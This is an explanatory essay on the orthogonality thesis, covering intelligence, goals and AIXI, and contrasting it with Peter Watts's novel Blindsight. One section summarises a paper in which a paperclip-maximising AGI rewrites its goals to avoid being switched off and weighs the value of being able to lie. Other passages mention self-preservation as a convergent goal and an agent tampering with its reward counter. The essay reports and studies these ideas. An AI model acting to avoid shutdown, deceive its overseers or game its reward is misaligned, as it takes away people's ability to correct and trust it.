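# The orthogonality thesis, and Peter Watts's novel Blindsight as an illustration of it

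## Intelligence, goals and consciousness: the terms and the two works

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), that a mind's intelligence and its goals can vary separately. A very intelligent agent could in principle pursue almost any goal, from curing diseases to counting grains of sand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and it has figured in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI ever since. Peter Watts's 2006 science fiction novel *Blindsight* describes aliens that are more intelligent than people but have no conscious experience. The novel is therefore about how intelligence relates to consciousness rather than to goals, and the two relationships are easy to confuse, partly because the key words each have several meanings.

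### The two works

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is a fifteen-page paper published in *Minds and Machines* in May 2012, when Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Besides orthogonality, it presents the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. Bostrom describes the arguments for both theses as brief, but the paper has been influential. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, treat the orthogonality thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The idea of orthogonality is older than the name. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced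 Artificial Intelligence*, had already imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. This paperclip maximiser is now the stock example.

Watts is a Canadian writer with a doctorate in zoology who has worked as a marine-mammal biologist. Tor Books published *Blindsight* in October 2006 after seven major publishers had turned it down, as Watts recalled in SFFWorld's *Interview with Peter Watts* (2007). It was nominated for a Hugo, and Watts put the whole text on his website for free. In the novel, a crew from Earth meets creatures called scramblers. In *Notes and References*, the book's long appendix of scientific sources, Watts describes the novel as a thought experiment and calls the relation between sentience and intelligence the heart of the exercise.

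Blindsight came out six years before the orthogonality thesis had a name, and Watts did not write it to illustrate the thesis. He told SFFWorld that the idea came from a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins in the afterword to a collection of essays. Dawkins had said that nobody knows what consciousness is good for, since one can imagine a robot, shaped by natural selection, that behaves exactly as people do. Watts thought about this for more than ten years without finding an answer, then built a story on the possibility that consciousness has no use and is a fluke or even a handicap. In highlights of a 2014 question-and-answer session on the Tor/Forge Blog, he said he had not believed the idea while writing and only thought it would make an awesome punchline, but that the evidence for it had grown since.

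Bostrom and Watts both want readers to stop assuming that other minds resemble ours. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would have human tastes. Watts told SFFWorld that he was tired of aliens who are basically humans in rubber suits. Bostrom is concerned with what a different kind of mind would want, and Watts with whether it would feel anything.

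### What "intelligence" means

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In this sense, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can predict what will happen and work out how to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Many AI researchers use a similar definition. Müller and Cannon cite one that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than seventy others, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Even *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper that disputes the thesis, starts by distinguishing intelligence, the knowledge and reasoning that an agent uses to reach its goals, from values, the criteria for which goals are worth pursuing.

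An example Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how narrow this notion of intelligence is. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but holds that the man could still be highly intelligent, since he might plan for his strange preference with perfect foresight. The narrow sense is useful because someone who wants to know what a powerful system will do needs to know how good it is at getting results, which is a separate question from whether its aims deserve approval.

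Some other writers use "intelligence" more broadly, to include wisdom. Bostrom came close to this in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and listed "general wisdom" among the fields. He repeated the list in 2003, in the same paper that describes the paperclip machine. That definition is consistent with the machine only if "wisdom" means good judgement that a mind can use for any goal, without having to care about the right things. By 2012 Bostrom was explicit that nobody should assume a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as humility and benevolence.

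Researchers who study wisdom disagree about where it begins. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) says that an intelligent system accepts a goal and optimises within it, whereas wisdom involves asking whether the goal is worth pursuing, though it acknowledges that the boundary is not sharp. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) emphasises metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own ways of thinking, and presents it as a route to safer AI. But metacognition looks useful for bad goals as well as good ones, so much of wisdom in that sense would count as intelligence in Bostrom's.

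In another sense, intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that an agent able to determine which goals are worth pursuing could form its own view of the goals others assign it, and might resist them. Müller and Cannon similarly distinguish "instrumental intelligence", which finds ways to reach a given goal, from "general intelligence" of the human kind, which can also reflect on the goal. They argue that a person brought up to care only about counting sand grains could think it over and stop.

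If intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, as *Architectural Wisdom* notes. The thesis is much easier to defend using Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Although a sceptic may suspect that this definition settles the question, someone could accept it and still doubt that anything could become extremely good at prediction and planning without also starting to question its goals.

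In these terms, a superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at reasoning and planning in almost every domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify, because it was good only at chess. According to Bostrom, a company or the scientific community does not qualify either. Each does things no single person could do, but neither is integrated enough to count as one intellect, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

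### Goals and utility functions

A final goal, or terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is an instrumental goal for practically everyone who does it. People file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they really care about, such as their children or playing the cello. They would stop filing if the tax office abolished the return, but someone who plays the cello for love of music would keep playing even if it never earned any money. A final goal can be trivial, it can change, and an agent can have several, because "final" means only that the chain of reasons stops there. The parent and the cellist have different final goals but file the same form, which is a small example of instrumental convergence.

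Economists and AI researchers often write an agent's final goals as a utility function. This is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, with higher scores for the outcomes the agent prefers. In symbols, U(outcome) is a number. For the paperclip maximiser the rule is very short:

U(outcome) = the number of paperclips in that outcome

An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to. Standard decision theory, which Müller and Cannon summarise, therefore tells it to multiply the score of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results:

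expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the machine can use a reliable press that is certain to make 100 paperclips, or an experimental one with even odds of making 300 or none. The experimental press has an expected utility of 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150, compared with 100 for the reliable one, so the machine chooses it. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is used to think of the options and estimate the probabilities accurately, while the utility function U specifies the goal. An engineer could replace "paperclips" with "patients cured" in U and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged, which is roughly the idea behind the orthogonality thesis.

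Real agents don't fit this theory neatly. Müller and Cannon stress that it describes how a rational agent should choose and is a poor guide to how people actually choose. They also note that decision theorists have paid very little attention to how an agent might revise U itself. Bostrom doubts that humans have one identifiable top goal, given our many competing drives. A utility function is best read as a way of writing down a goal. An agent can have a goal in this sense without storing a table of scores or feeling any want.

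### Consciousness and what people confuse it with

Discussions of machine and alien minds often run together four things that a simple chess program helps to pull apart:

- Competent behaviour is doing well at a task. The best chess programs plainly have it, since they beat every human player.
- Understanding of meaning is a grasp of what one's symbols are about. A chess program optimises its play, as Müller and Cannon observe, but knows nothing about the rest of the world, or even what the pieces look like. It handles the bishop's moves perfectly and has no concept of a bishop.
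- Self-awareness is representing oneself as a self. An ordinary chess program represents the board and leaves itself out. A programmer could add a module that tracks the program's own typical mistakes, and it would then have at least a crude model of itself.
- Consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. Few people suppose that losing a queen hurts the program. How well it plays does not settle the matter, and the extra module would not obviously change anything.

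Conversely, a dog with a thorn in its paw is in pain but cannot play chess. These examples don't prove that a mind good at nearly everything could have some of the four without the others. A chess program is competent only at chess, and broad competence may require understanding, a self-model, or experience. Still, whether a mind has one of the four is a separate question from whether it has another, and evidence on one question is not automatically evidence on the other.

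The distinction between experience and self-awareness matters for reading Watts, who uses "sentience", "self-awareness" and "consciousness" more or less interchangeably. In the notes to the novel, he asks what survival value there could be in obsessing over a sunset, which is a question about experience. He then notes that orangutans consistently recognise themselves in mirrors while chimpanzees do so only half the time, and suggests, not very seriously, that sentience might be a phase that chimpanzees are growing out of. But mirror tests bear on self-awareness, and an animal could fail one and still feel a great deal. Watts also writes that a creature could track the intentions of others without being at all self-reflective. If that is right, skilled social behaviour doesn't require self-awareness, but it remains open whether such a creature has experiences.

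Bostrom mostly sets consciousness aside. His 1998 definition of superintelligence explicitly leaves open whether such a mind would be conscious, and in 2003 he qualified a mention of a machine's inner conscious life with "if it has one". He is just as noncommittal about subjective experience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Cannon quote. In an endnote, he also makes no assumption about whether a machine would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, and calls the question irrelevant to the book's concerns.

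### Two claims of independence

A paperclip maximiser that felt joy at every new paperclip would be a perfectly good example of high intelligence with an odd goal, and no example at all of intelligence without experience. An unfeeling machine devoted to human welfare would show that intelligence can do without consciousness, but its goal would be one that most people share. So a person can accept either of these claims and reject the other:

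- Intelligence and final goals: an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal.
- Intelligence and consciousness: an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have no experiences at all.

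## What the thesis says and what it does not say

The orthogonality thesis proper is the claim about intelligence and final goals. Bostrom writes that they "are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary," by which he means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal".

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom has in mind a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. The graph is only a loose picture, because goals have no natural order and it is hard to say what their axis would measure. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and also warns that many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". That would be a statistical claim about the minds that actually come to exist,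 and Bostrom's qualifiers show that he was claiming something weaker.

### "More or less"

Bostrom mentions three kinds of exception to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A thermostat, for example, could not hold the goal of promoting human flourishing. A goal also has to be built into how an agent makes decisions before it counts as the agent's goal, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A program that stores the words "cure malaria" in a file it never opens does not have that goal. Finally, an intelligent mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid.

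Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, writes more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". The paper defends a narrower version, which excludes every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence. Such goals include the wish to be less efficient and the wish to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient. Armstrong also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use. If describing a goal takes five planets' worth of material, or checking it takes twenty years, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable timescale.

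The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is feasibly simple and does not refer to their intelligence. Armstrong discusses only high intelligence because one can always make an agent less intelligent. That argument is not quite right, since an agent made stupid enough could no longer hold a complicated goal, but this matters little because the dispute is about highly intelligent agents.

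Armstrong allows goals that are impossible to achieve. An agent could set out to disprove modus ponens, the rule that B follows from "A" and "if A then B". It would fail, but people also have goals they will never reach.

None of these exceptions supports the objection that a paperclip maximiser is absurd. The goal "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short and does not mention intelligence. *AGI Ruin*, a statement of the case for AI danger by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, limits the thesis to "any compact goal", and maximising paperclips clearly meets that condition.

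### "Possible agents"

Bostrom leads up to the thesis by imagining a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, fairly tight cluster. The personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people are used to comparing humans with one another. An observer who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose, and a microscope would show the same types of neuron in the same layers. Bostrom adds that differences which look small can still have profound effects. An intelligent alien could be much further from the human cluster, but it too would be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its young.

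An artificial mind need not care about any of those things for their own sake. Bostrom deliberately chose pointless goals to illustrate what it might care about instead. It might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone, meaning all the places and times it could ever affect. The paperclip maximiser is a useful example because nobody is likely to think its goal is secretly wise. If the example were a superintelligence devoted to knowledge or beauty, readers could still think that its intelligence had led it to something worthwhile.

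The word "possible" also means that the thesis requires only that some design in this space could have a given goal, not that every design could. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article by Yudkowsky and other editors, gives the example of AIXI-tl, a mathematical blueprint for an agent. AIXI-tl can only care about its sensory input, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world. This doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that some other design could have the diamond goal.

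The size of mind space is some reason to expect such designs. Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one to have a given property. But this argument works for any property, including believing that 2 + 2 = 5, and minds that believe that might be feeble or never arise in practice. The original Arbital version of *Orthogonality Thesis* concedes that for someone who starts out sceptical, the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" form of the thesis. The picture of mind space does more to weaken the assumption that an AI would be a strange kind of person than to show what a very capable AI could want.

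### "In principle"

Bostrom explains the remaining qualifier in his fourth footnote. The thesis implies that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but "it does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even if engineers knew how to build the intelligence.

Much of the disagreement about orthogonality comes from people defending or attacking claims of different strength. For the paperclip maximiser, the main ones are these:

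- Logical possibility: the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser contains no contradiction.
- Physical possibility: one could exist in our universe, with the matter, energy and time available here.
- No extra difficulty: a superintelligence that wants paperclips would be no harder to build, and no less efficient, than one with another goal.
- Likelihood: the AI systems that people actually build have a substantial chance of ending up with goals like this.

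According to the footnote, Bostrom's thesis is about what is logically possible. Elsewhere in the paper, he also says that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. This is a separate claim about engineering, and it does not follow from the thesis. If anything, it conflicts with the claim of no extra difficulty, because it means some goals are harder to build into an AI than others.

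Armstrong argues first that an agent with a given goal is physically possible in theory, and then that humans could build one, assuming they could build AI at all. He acknowledges that his arguments make the second claim more probable but don't prove it. He therefore falls back on a weaker statement, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. The Effective Altruism Forum post objects that this wording is ambiguous. Armstrong probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily think he meant that all combinations are about equally likely.

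Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, a mind could feasibly work on the problem of making paperclips, so some possible agent works on it because it wants paperclips. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and its thinking would be only as difficult as the problem of getting paperclips.

To explain the strong form, he imagines that wealthy aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and they would still remember to grow food. The strong form implies that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people, or a superintelligence, doing it for the money. The strong form would be false if the agent could keep its goal only by having a mental blind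 spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, since the blind spot would make it less capable than one that makes paperclips for money. The strong form does not imply that an agent could achieve the impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do for any amount of money.

The strong form is mainly about how well a finished agent would think, not whether people could give it the goal. The Arbital article lists a separate claim that at least one humanly feasible method of building advanced AI lets its builders choose the goal freely. Someone could accept the strong form and still doubt this second claim.

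The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in the strong form. In comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough for a paperclip maximiser to be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had been thinking of a stricter standard, on which the gap would shrink towards nothing as systems became more sophisticated, and said that even the 50% version was at most "very likely". He raised the possibility that agents must work constantly to stop their internal processes from spreading for their own sake. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence might need less of this effort and so have an advantage. He also expected that if some goals were harder to pursue efficiently, human values were more likely to be among them than paperclips. The disadvantage might be modest, though. In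 his rough model of a race between two AI projects, one with a 5% productivity handicap still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive.

Many critics accept Bostrom's thesis but reject a stronger claim about which minds are likely to arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. It denies that training, competition and self-improvement would plausibly produce one, since they would favour agents that value intelligence itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly treats the separation of intelligence from goals as possible in theory but highly unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs. Bostrom's thesis would still be true if these criticisms were entirely right, but the thesis alone does not justify worry about the AI systems that people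 will actually build.

Whether a strange goal adds difficulty also does not determine how likely it is. Such a goal might be common because developers keep producing it by accident, even if it makes an agent somewhat less efficient, and one that adds no difficulty might be rare because nobody wants it.

### When a clever agent has reason to change its goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström distinguish weak and strong forms in a different way, according to the agent's surroundings. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, observe that "can freely vary" is ambiguous. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) Their two readings are:

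strong: in every environment, more or less every level of intelligence is compatible with more or less every final goal

weak: for more or less every such pair, there is at least one environment in which the two are compatible

They argue against the strong reading with a story. A paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but once it was safe it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the programmers know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check this. To discourage blackmailers, it also makes itself hate giving in to threats. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into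 paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

This seems to contradict the usual argument that an agent will protect its goals. A paperclip maximiser would normally reject a switch to making thumbtacks because it would result in fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues accept that argument but note that other agents may respond to the change. For example, the machine might expect to make 1,000 paperclips before the programmers switch it off if it keeps its goal, but a million if it adopts a mixed goal and they let it run. Adopting the mixed goal would then serve the original one better. Most such cases probably meet three conditions: the agent expects to do better by its old goal if it changes, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

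The paper applies this to several situations from game theory, the study of how agents should act when results depend on what others do. In one, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would truly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would both get nothing.

Another example shows why an agent might not make itself honest. The agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they are unsure. An agent known to be incapable of lying will say its castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. An agent known to be capable of lying can't convince attackers that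 its castle is strong, so it always suffers the smaller loss of a raid. The agent may be better off able to lie if always being raided is less bad than losing the castle half the time.

How far the goal changes depends on the competition. Miller and colleagues consider three settings:

- An AGI far more powerful than everyone else can ignore what others think of its goals, and in this case they say the full thesis holds.
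- An AGI with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes, and a smarter one will understand better which changes pay.
- In a "hyper-competitive" world, many AGIs with the same technology fight over the resources they need to survive, do not coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind.

In the paper's simple model of the hyper-competitive world, an AGI devotes a fraction p of its utility function to influencing other agents and 1 − p to everything else it cares about, and its resources increase with p. If many AGIs are struggling to survive, competition pushes p towards 1, and the survivors might all end up with nearly the same goals, whatever they started with. An AGI that began as a paperclip maximiser would probably still value paperclips a little, because it would have agreed only to changes that it expected to produce more of them.

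These are counterexamples to the strong reading because they describe environments in which a highly intelligent AGI does not keep paperclips as its only goal. They don't affect the weak reading, which needs only one environment where high intelligence and that goal are compatible, such as one where the AGI has no rivals. The journal version of the paper makes this clearer by adding the word "Strong" to its title, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. According to its abstract, nothing in the analysis weakens arguments about the risks of AGI.

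The argument is plausible but rests on demanding assumptions. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, an agent would do better by only pretending to change its goal, so it has reason to make a real change only where pretending is hard. The argument is also mostly compatible with Armstrong's version of the thesis. He claims only that agents with each combination of goals and intelligence can exist, and explicitly avoids claiming that the two can vary freely over time. The machine in the story is such an agent just before it rewrites itself, since it is already clever and cares only about paperclips. Bostrom himself noted in 2012 that an agent might adopt a new final goal, such as honouring its commitments, so that others would trust it.

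### What does not follow

The thesis does not imply that an AI's goals will be random. A cook could put any amount of salt in a soup, but does not choose the amount at random. Armstrong argues that a specific team will build the first such AIs, with specific methods and purposes, and will probably aim for a narrow range of the possible goals. He concludes that the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

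The misreading may be common, though the evidence is thin. In a poll reported in the Effective Altruism Forum post, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Both samples are tiny, and the post acknowledges that some people may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication".

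The thesis also does not imply that AI will be hostile. Bostrom's graph has a point for an AI devoted to human welfare, just as it has one for an AI devoted to paperclips. Yudkowsky uses the thesis as a premise in arguing that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that if people fail, the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis similarly, as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Even the paperclip maximiser is not hostile to people. The reason to expect conflict with it is instrumental convergence, a separate thesis.

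Finally, a wide range of possible goals does not make a particular agent unpredictable. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do:

- Design competence. If the designers can make an agent stably pursue the goal they choose, then it will pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. Knowing who will build it and what they want may be enough to predict something about it before it exists. But the "if" is a large one. Programmers may give an AI exactly the goals they intended, as Armstrong notes, and only later realise that these were not what they really wanted.
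- Inheritance. If engineers create a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, it may have that person's motivations, and may keep some of them even after they make it superintelligent. Bostrom advises caution here, since the copying or the later enhancements could easily corrupt them.
- Convergent instrumental reasons. Because of instrumental convergence, observers who know almost nothing about an agent's final goal may still be able to predict some of its instrumental ones. This method becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, since a smarter agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. The predictions are about its aims rather than its exact actions, and a superintelligence might pursue those aims in ways that nobody had thought of, perhaps using physics that humans have not discovered.

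## The arguments that any goal can be joined to high intelligence

The simplest argument for the orthogonality thesis is based on how a planning program works. In a 2013 paper, Armstrong tries to extend the conclusion to AI that people could build. Bostrom also supports the thesis with the philosopher David Hume's view of what moves people to act.

### Swapping the goal of a planner

The argument from planners has three premises:

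1. A planner can work by predicting what each action would lead to, scoring the possible outcomes with a utility function, and choosing the action with the highest expected score.
2. Such a planner becomes more intelligent by predicting more accurately and by finding better actions to consider.
3. Nothing in the prediction or the search requires one utility function rather than another.

If these are true, a planner of this kind could have any goal that a utility function can express, however intelligent it is. In symbols, it chooses the action

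a* = argmax over a of Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

This is the expected-utility rule from earlier, where a is an action and o is an outcome. Σ means adding up over all outcomes, and "argmax" picks the action with the largest total.

Suppose a town council will turn an empty building into either a paperclip factory or a clinic. A machine can send the council a letter about jobs, a letter about health, or no letter. One version counts paperclips, and predicts 100 million from the factory and none from the clinic. Another counts patients, and predicts 1,000 from the clinic and 50 from the factory's first-aid room.

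| Action | P(factory) | P(clinic) | Expected paperclips (millions) | Expected patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter about jobs | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 335 |
| Letter about health | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 810 |
| No letter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 525 |

The 335 patients, for example, come from 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 1,000. The paperclip version writes about jobs and the patient version writes about health. Their calculations use the same probabilities, the same three actions and the same kind of sum, and differ only in the numbers in U.

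A better forecaster might take into account that the councillors distrust letters about jobs, and lower its estimate of the chance of a factory after such a letter to 40%. The paperclip version would then expect 40 million paperclips from writing about jobs and 50 million from staying silent, so it would send nothing. The patient version would still write about health. A machine with the goal of making paperclips can use better forecasting just as well as one with the goal of helping patients, and in this example only the paperclip version gains from it.

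Armstrong says the thesis would be "trivially true" of an AI with this design if its utility function is prescriptive, meaning a part of the program that the AI consults. A utility function can also be descriptive, meaning an observer's summary of what an agent prefers. For example, an economist can write down a function that fits a shopper's purchases, but cannot change the shopper's preferences by rewriting it.

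The premise that prediction and search don't depend on the goal needs some qualification, because the machine in the example already had its probabilities, whereas a real planner has to decide what to find out. The patient version has more reason to study disease and the paperclip version has more reason to study steel, so after a while they would know different things. This doesn't undermine the argument if each can learn whatever is useful for its goal. The Arbital article makes this point in reply to the worry that a paperclip maximiser would lack curiosity and neglect subjects like electromagnetism. If electromagnetism helps to make paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser would realise this at least as well as its critics do. The reply is less convincing for a beginner that can't yet tell which research will be useful, since a taste for novelty might lead it to useful discoveries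 it couldn't have predicted.

A more serious objection is that real minds may have no separate slot for a goal. Armstrong acknowledges that neural networks, evolved programs and humans are not built around a clear utility function, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". The thesis needs only one suitable design for each goal, so this objection does not refute it, but it does cast doubt on whether a design with a separate slot can become highly intelligent. The example had three actions and two outcomes. A planner that faces 20 decisions in a row, with ten options each time, has 10^20 possible plans, and the formula includes no method for searching them or for obtaining the probabilities.

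### AIXI, an ideal agent

Armstrong's argument starts with ideal agents and works towards real ones. Its premises are roughly these:

1. In theory, an extremely intelligent agent could have almost any goal.
2. If so, an intelligent agent that could physically exist could also have almost any goal.
3. If people can build human-level AI, they can give it a very wide range of goals.
4. Making AI superintelligent would not force its goals into a narrow set.

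For the claim about theory, Armstrong relies mainly on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI tries to get as much reward as possible in a world it initially knows nothing about. In each cycle, as Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

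AIXI chooses its actions as follows:

- It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works.
- It discards the programs that conflict with what has happened so far.
- It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so that simpler hypotheses count for more.
- It works out how much reward each possible plan would bring according to each program, averages the results using the weights, and takes the first step of the best plan.

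Suppose AIXI has pressed a button ten times and been rewarded each time. A 20-bit program predicts a reward for every press, and a 30-bit program predicts that the rewards stop after the tenth. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter one has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight, so AIXI has good reason to press again. If no reward comes, it discards the shorter program. Its plans can also depend on what it will see later, so Hutter's formula alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over what might happen next, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.

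AIXI is a planner with a general method for finding probabilities, and this method doesn't depend on what the rewards are for. Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, for example by connecting a paperclip counter to the agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes AIXI as the most intelligent agent by Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

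A counter is not quite the same as a goal, though, because AIXI would care about the reading and might tamper with the counter if that were easier than making paperclips. Armstrong mentions that measuring a goal raises difficult problems but sets them aside. Wyeth and Hutter partly fill this gap in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They replace the reward with a utility function that scores the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, and prove that a best policy exists whenever the function is continuous. Roughly, this means that events far enough in the future can change the score only slightly. The score still depends on what the agent does and observes, so a goal about diamonds nobody can see would have to be restated in terms of evidence for them.

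Wyeth and Hutter also give an example of a goal for which no policy is best. An agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time step when it presses. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This is only a minor exception to orthogonality, because an agent that presses at step 1,000 still gets 0.999.

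Armstrong's description of AIXI as the theoretically best agent is too strong. According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's own weights, but AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment. Its weights depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky choice of language can be disastrous. In one of their constructions, AIXI could start out about 99% sure that any departure from an arbitrary routine will lead to zero reward for ever. It then sticks to the routine as long as it expects the routine to earn more than about 1% of the maximum reward, and so never discovers its mistake.

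Extra exploration can reduce this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it for a while. The failures come from the agent's starting beliefs rather than its goal, so an AIXI with the goal of curing diseases could get stuck in the same way as one with the goal of making paperclips. Leike and Hutter's results therefore weaken the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent more than they weaken its use as an example of interchangeable goals.

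### From an ideal agent to a physical one

No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs it considers run forever without producing an answer, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Hutter calls AIXI more a theory or definition than an algorithm, because it is only limit-computable. This means a computer could keep revising its guess about AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could be sure when it had.

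AIXI can therefore support the claim that high intelligence and an odd goal are logically compatible, but it is not an agent that could exist in our universe. Armstrong points to computable variants such as AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is still far too demanding to run, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes starting beliefs that prevent it from acting at all. Genewein and colleagues say that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. Hutter reports that a single approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. None of these tasks required anything close to general intelligence.

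AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world. This makes its original form a poor test of whether an agent that examined its own goals would keep them. Genewein and colleagues say that a recent extension of the theory addresses AIXI's inability to represent itself. The Arbital article cites work on agents that can rewrite themselves while keeping a freely chosen goal. As of early 2017, these agents' computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. For example, 2^(2^5) is about 4 billion, while 2^(2^6) is about 18 billion billion. The article argues that a critic must explain why researchers could make such agents efficient for some goals but not for making paperclips. This challenge is reasonable, but it does not show that researchers could make the agents efficient for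 any goal.

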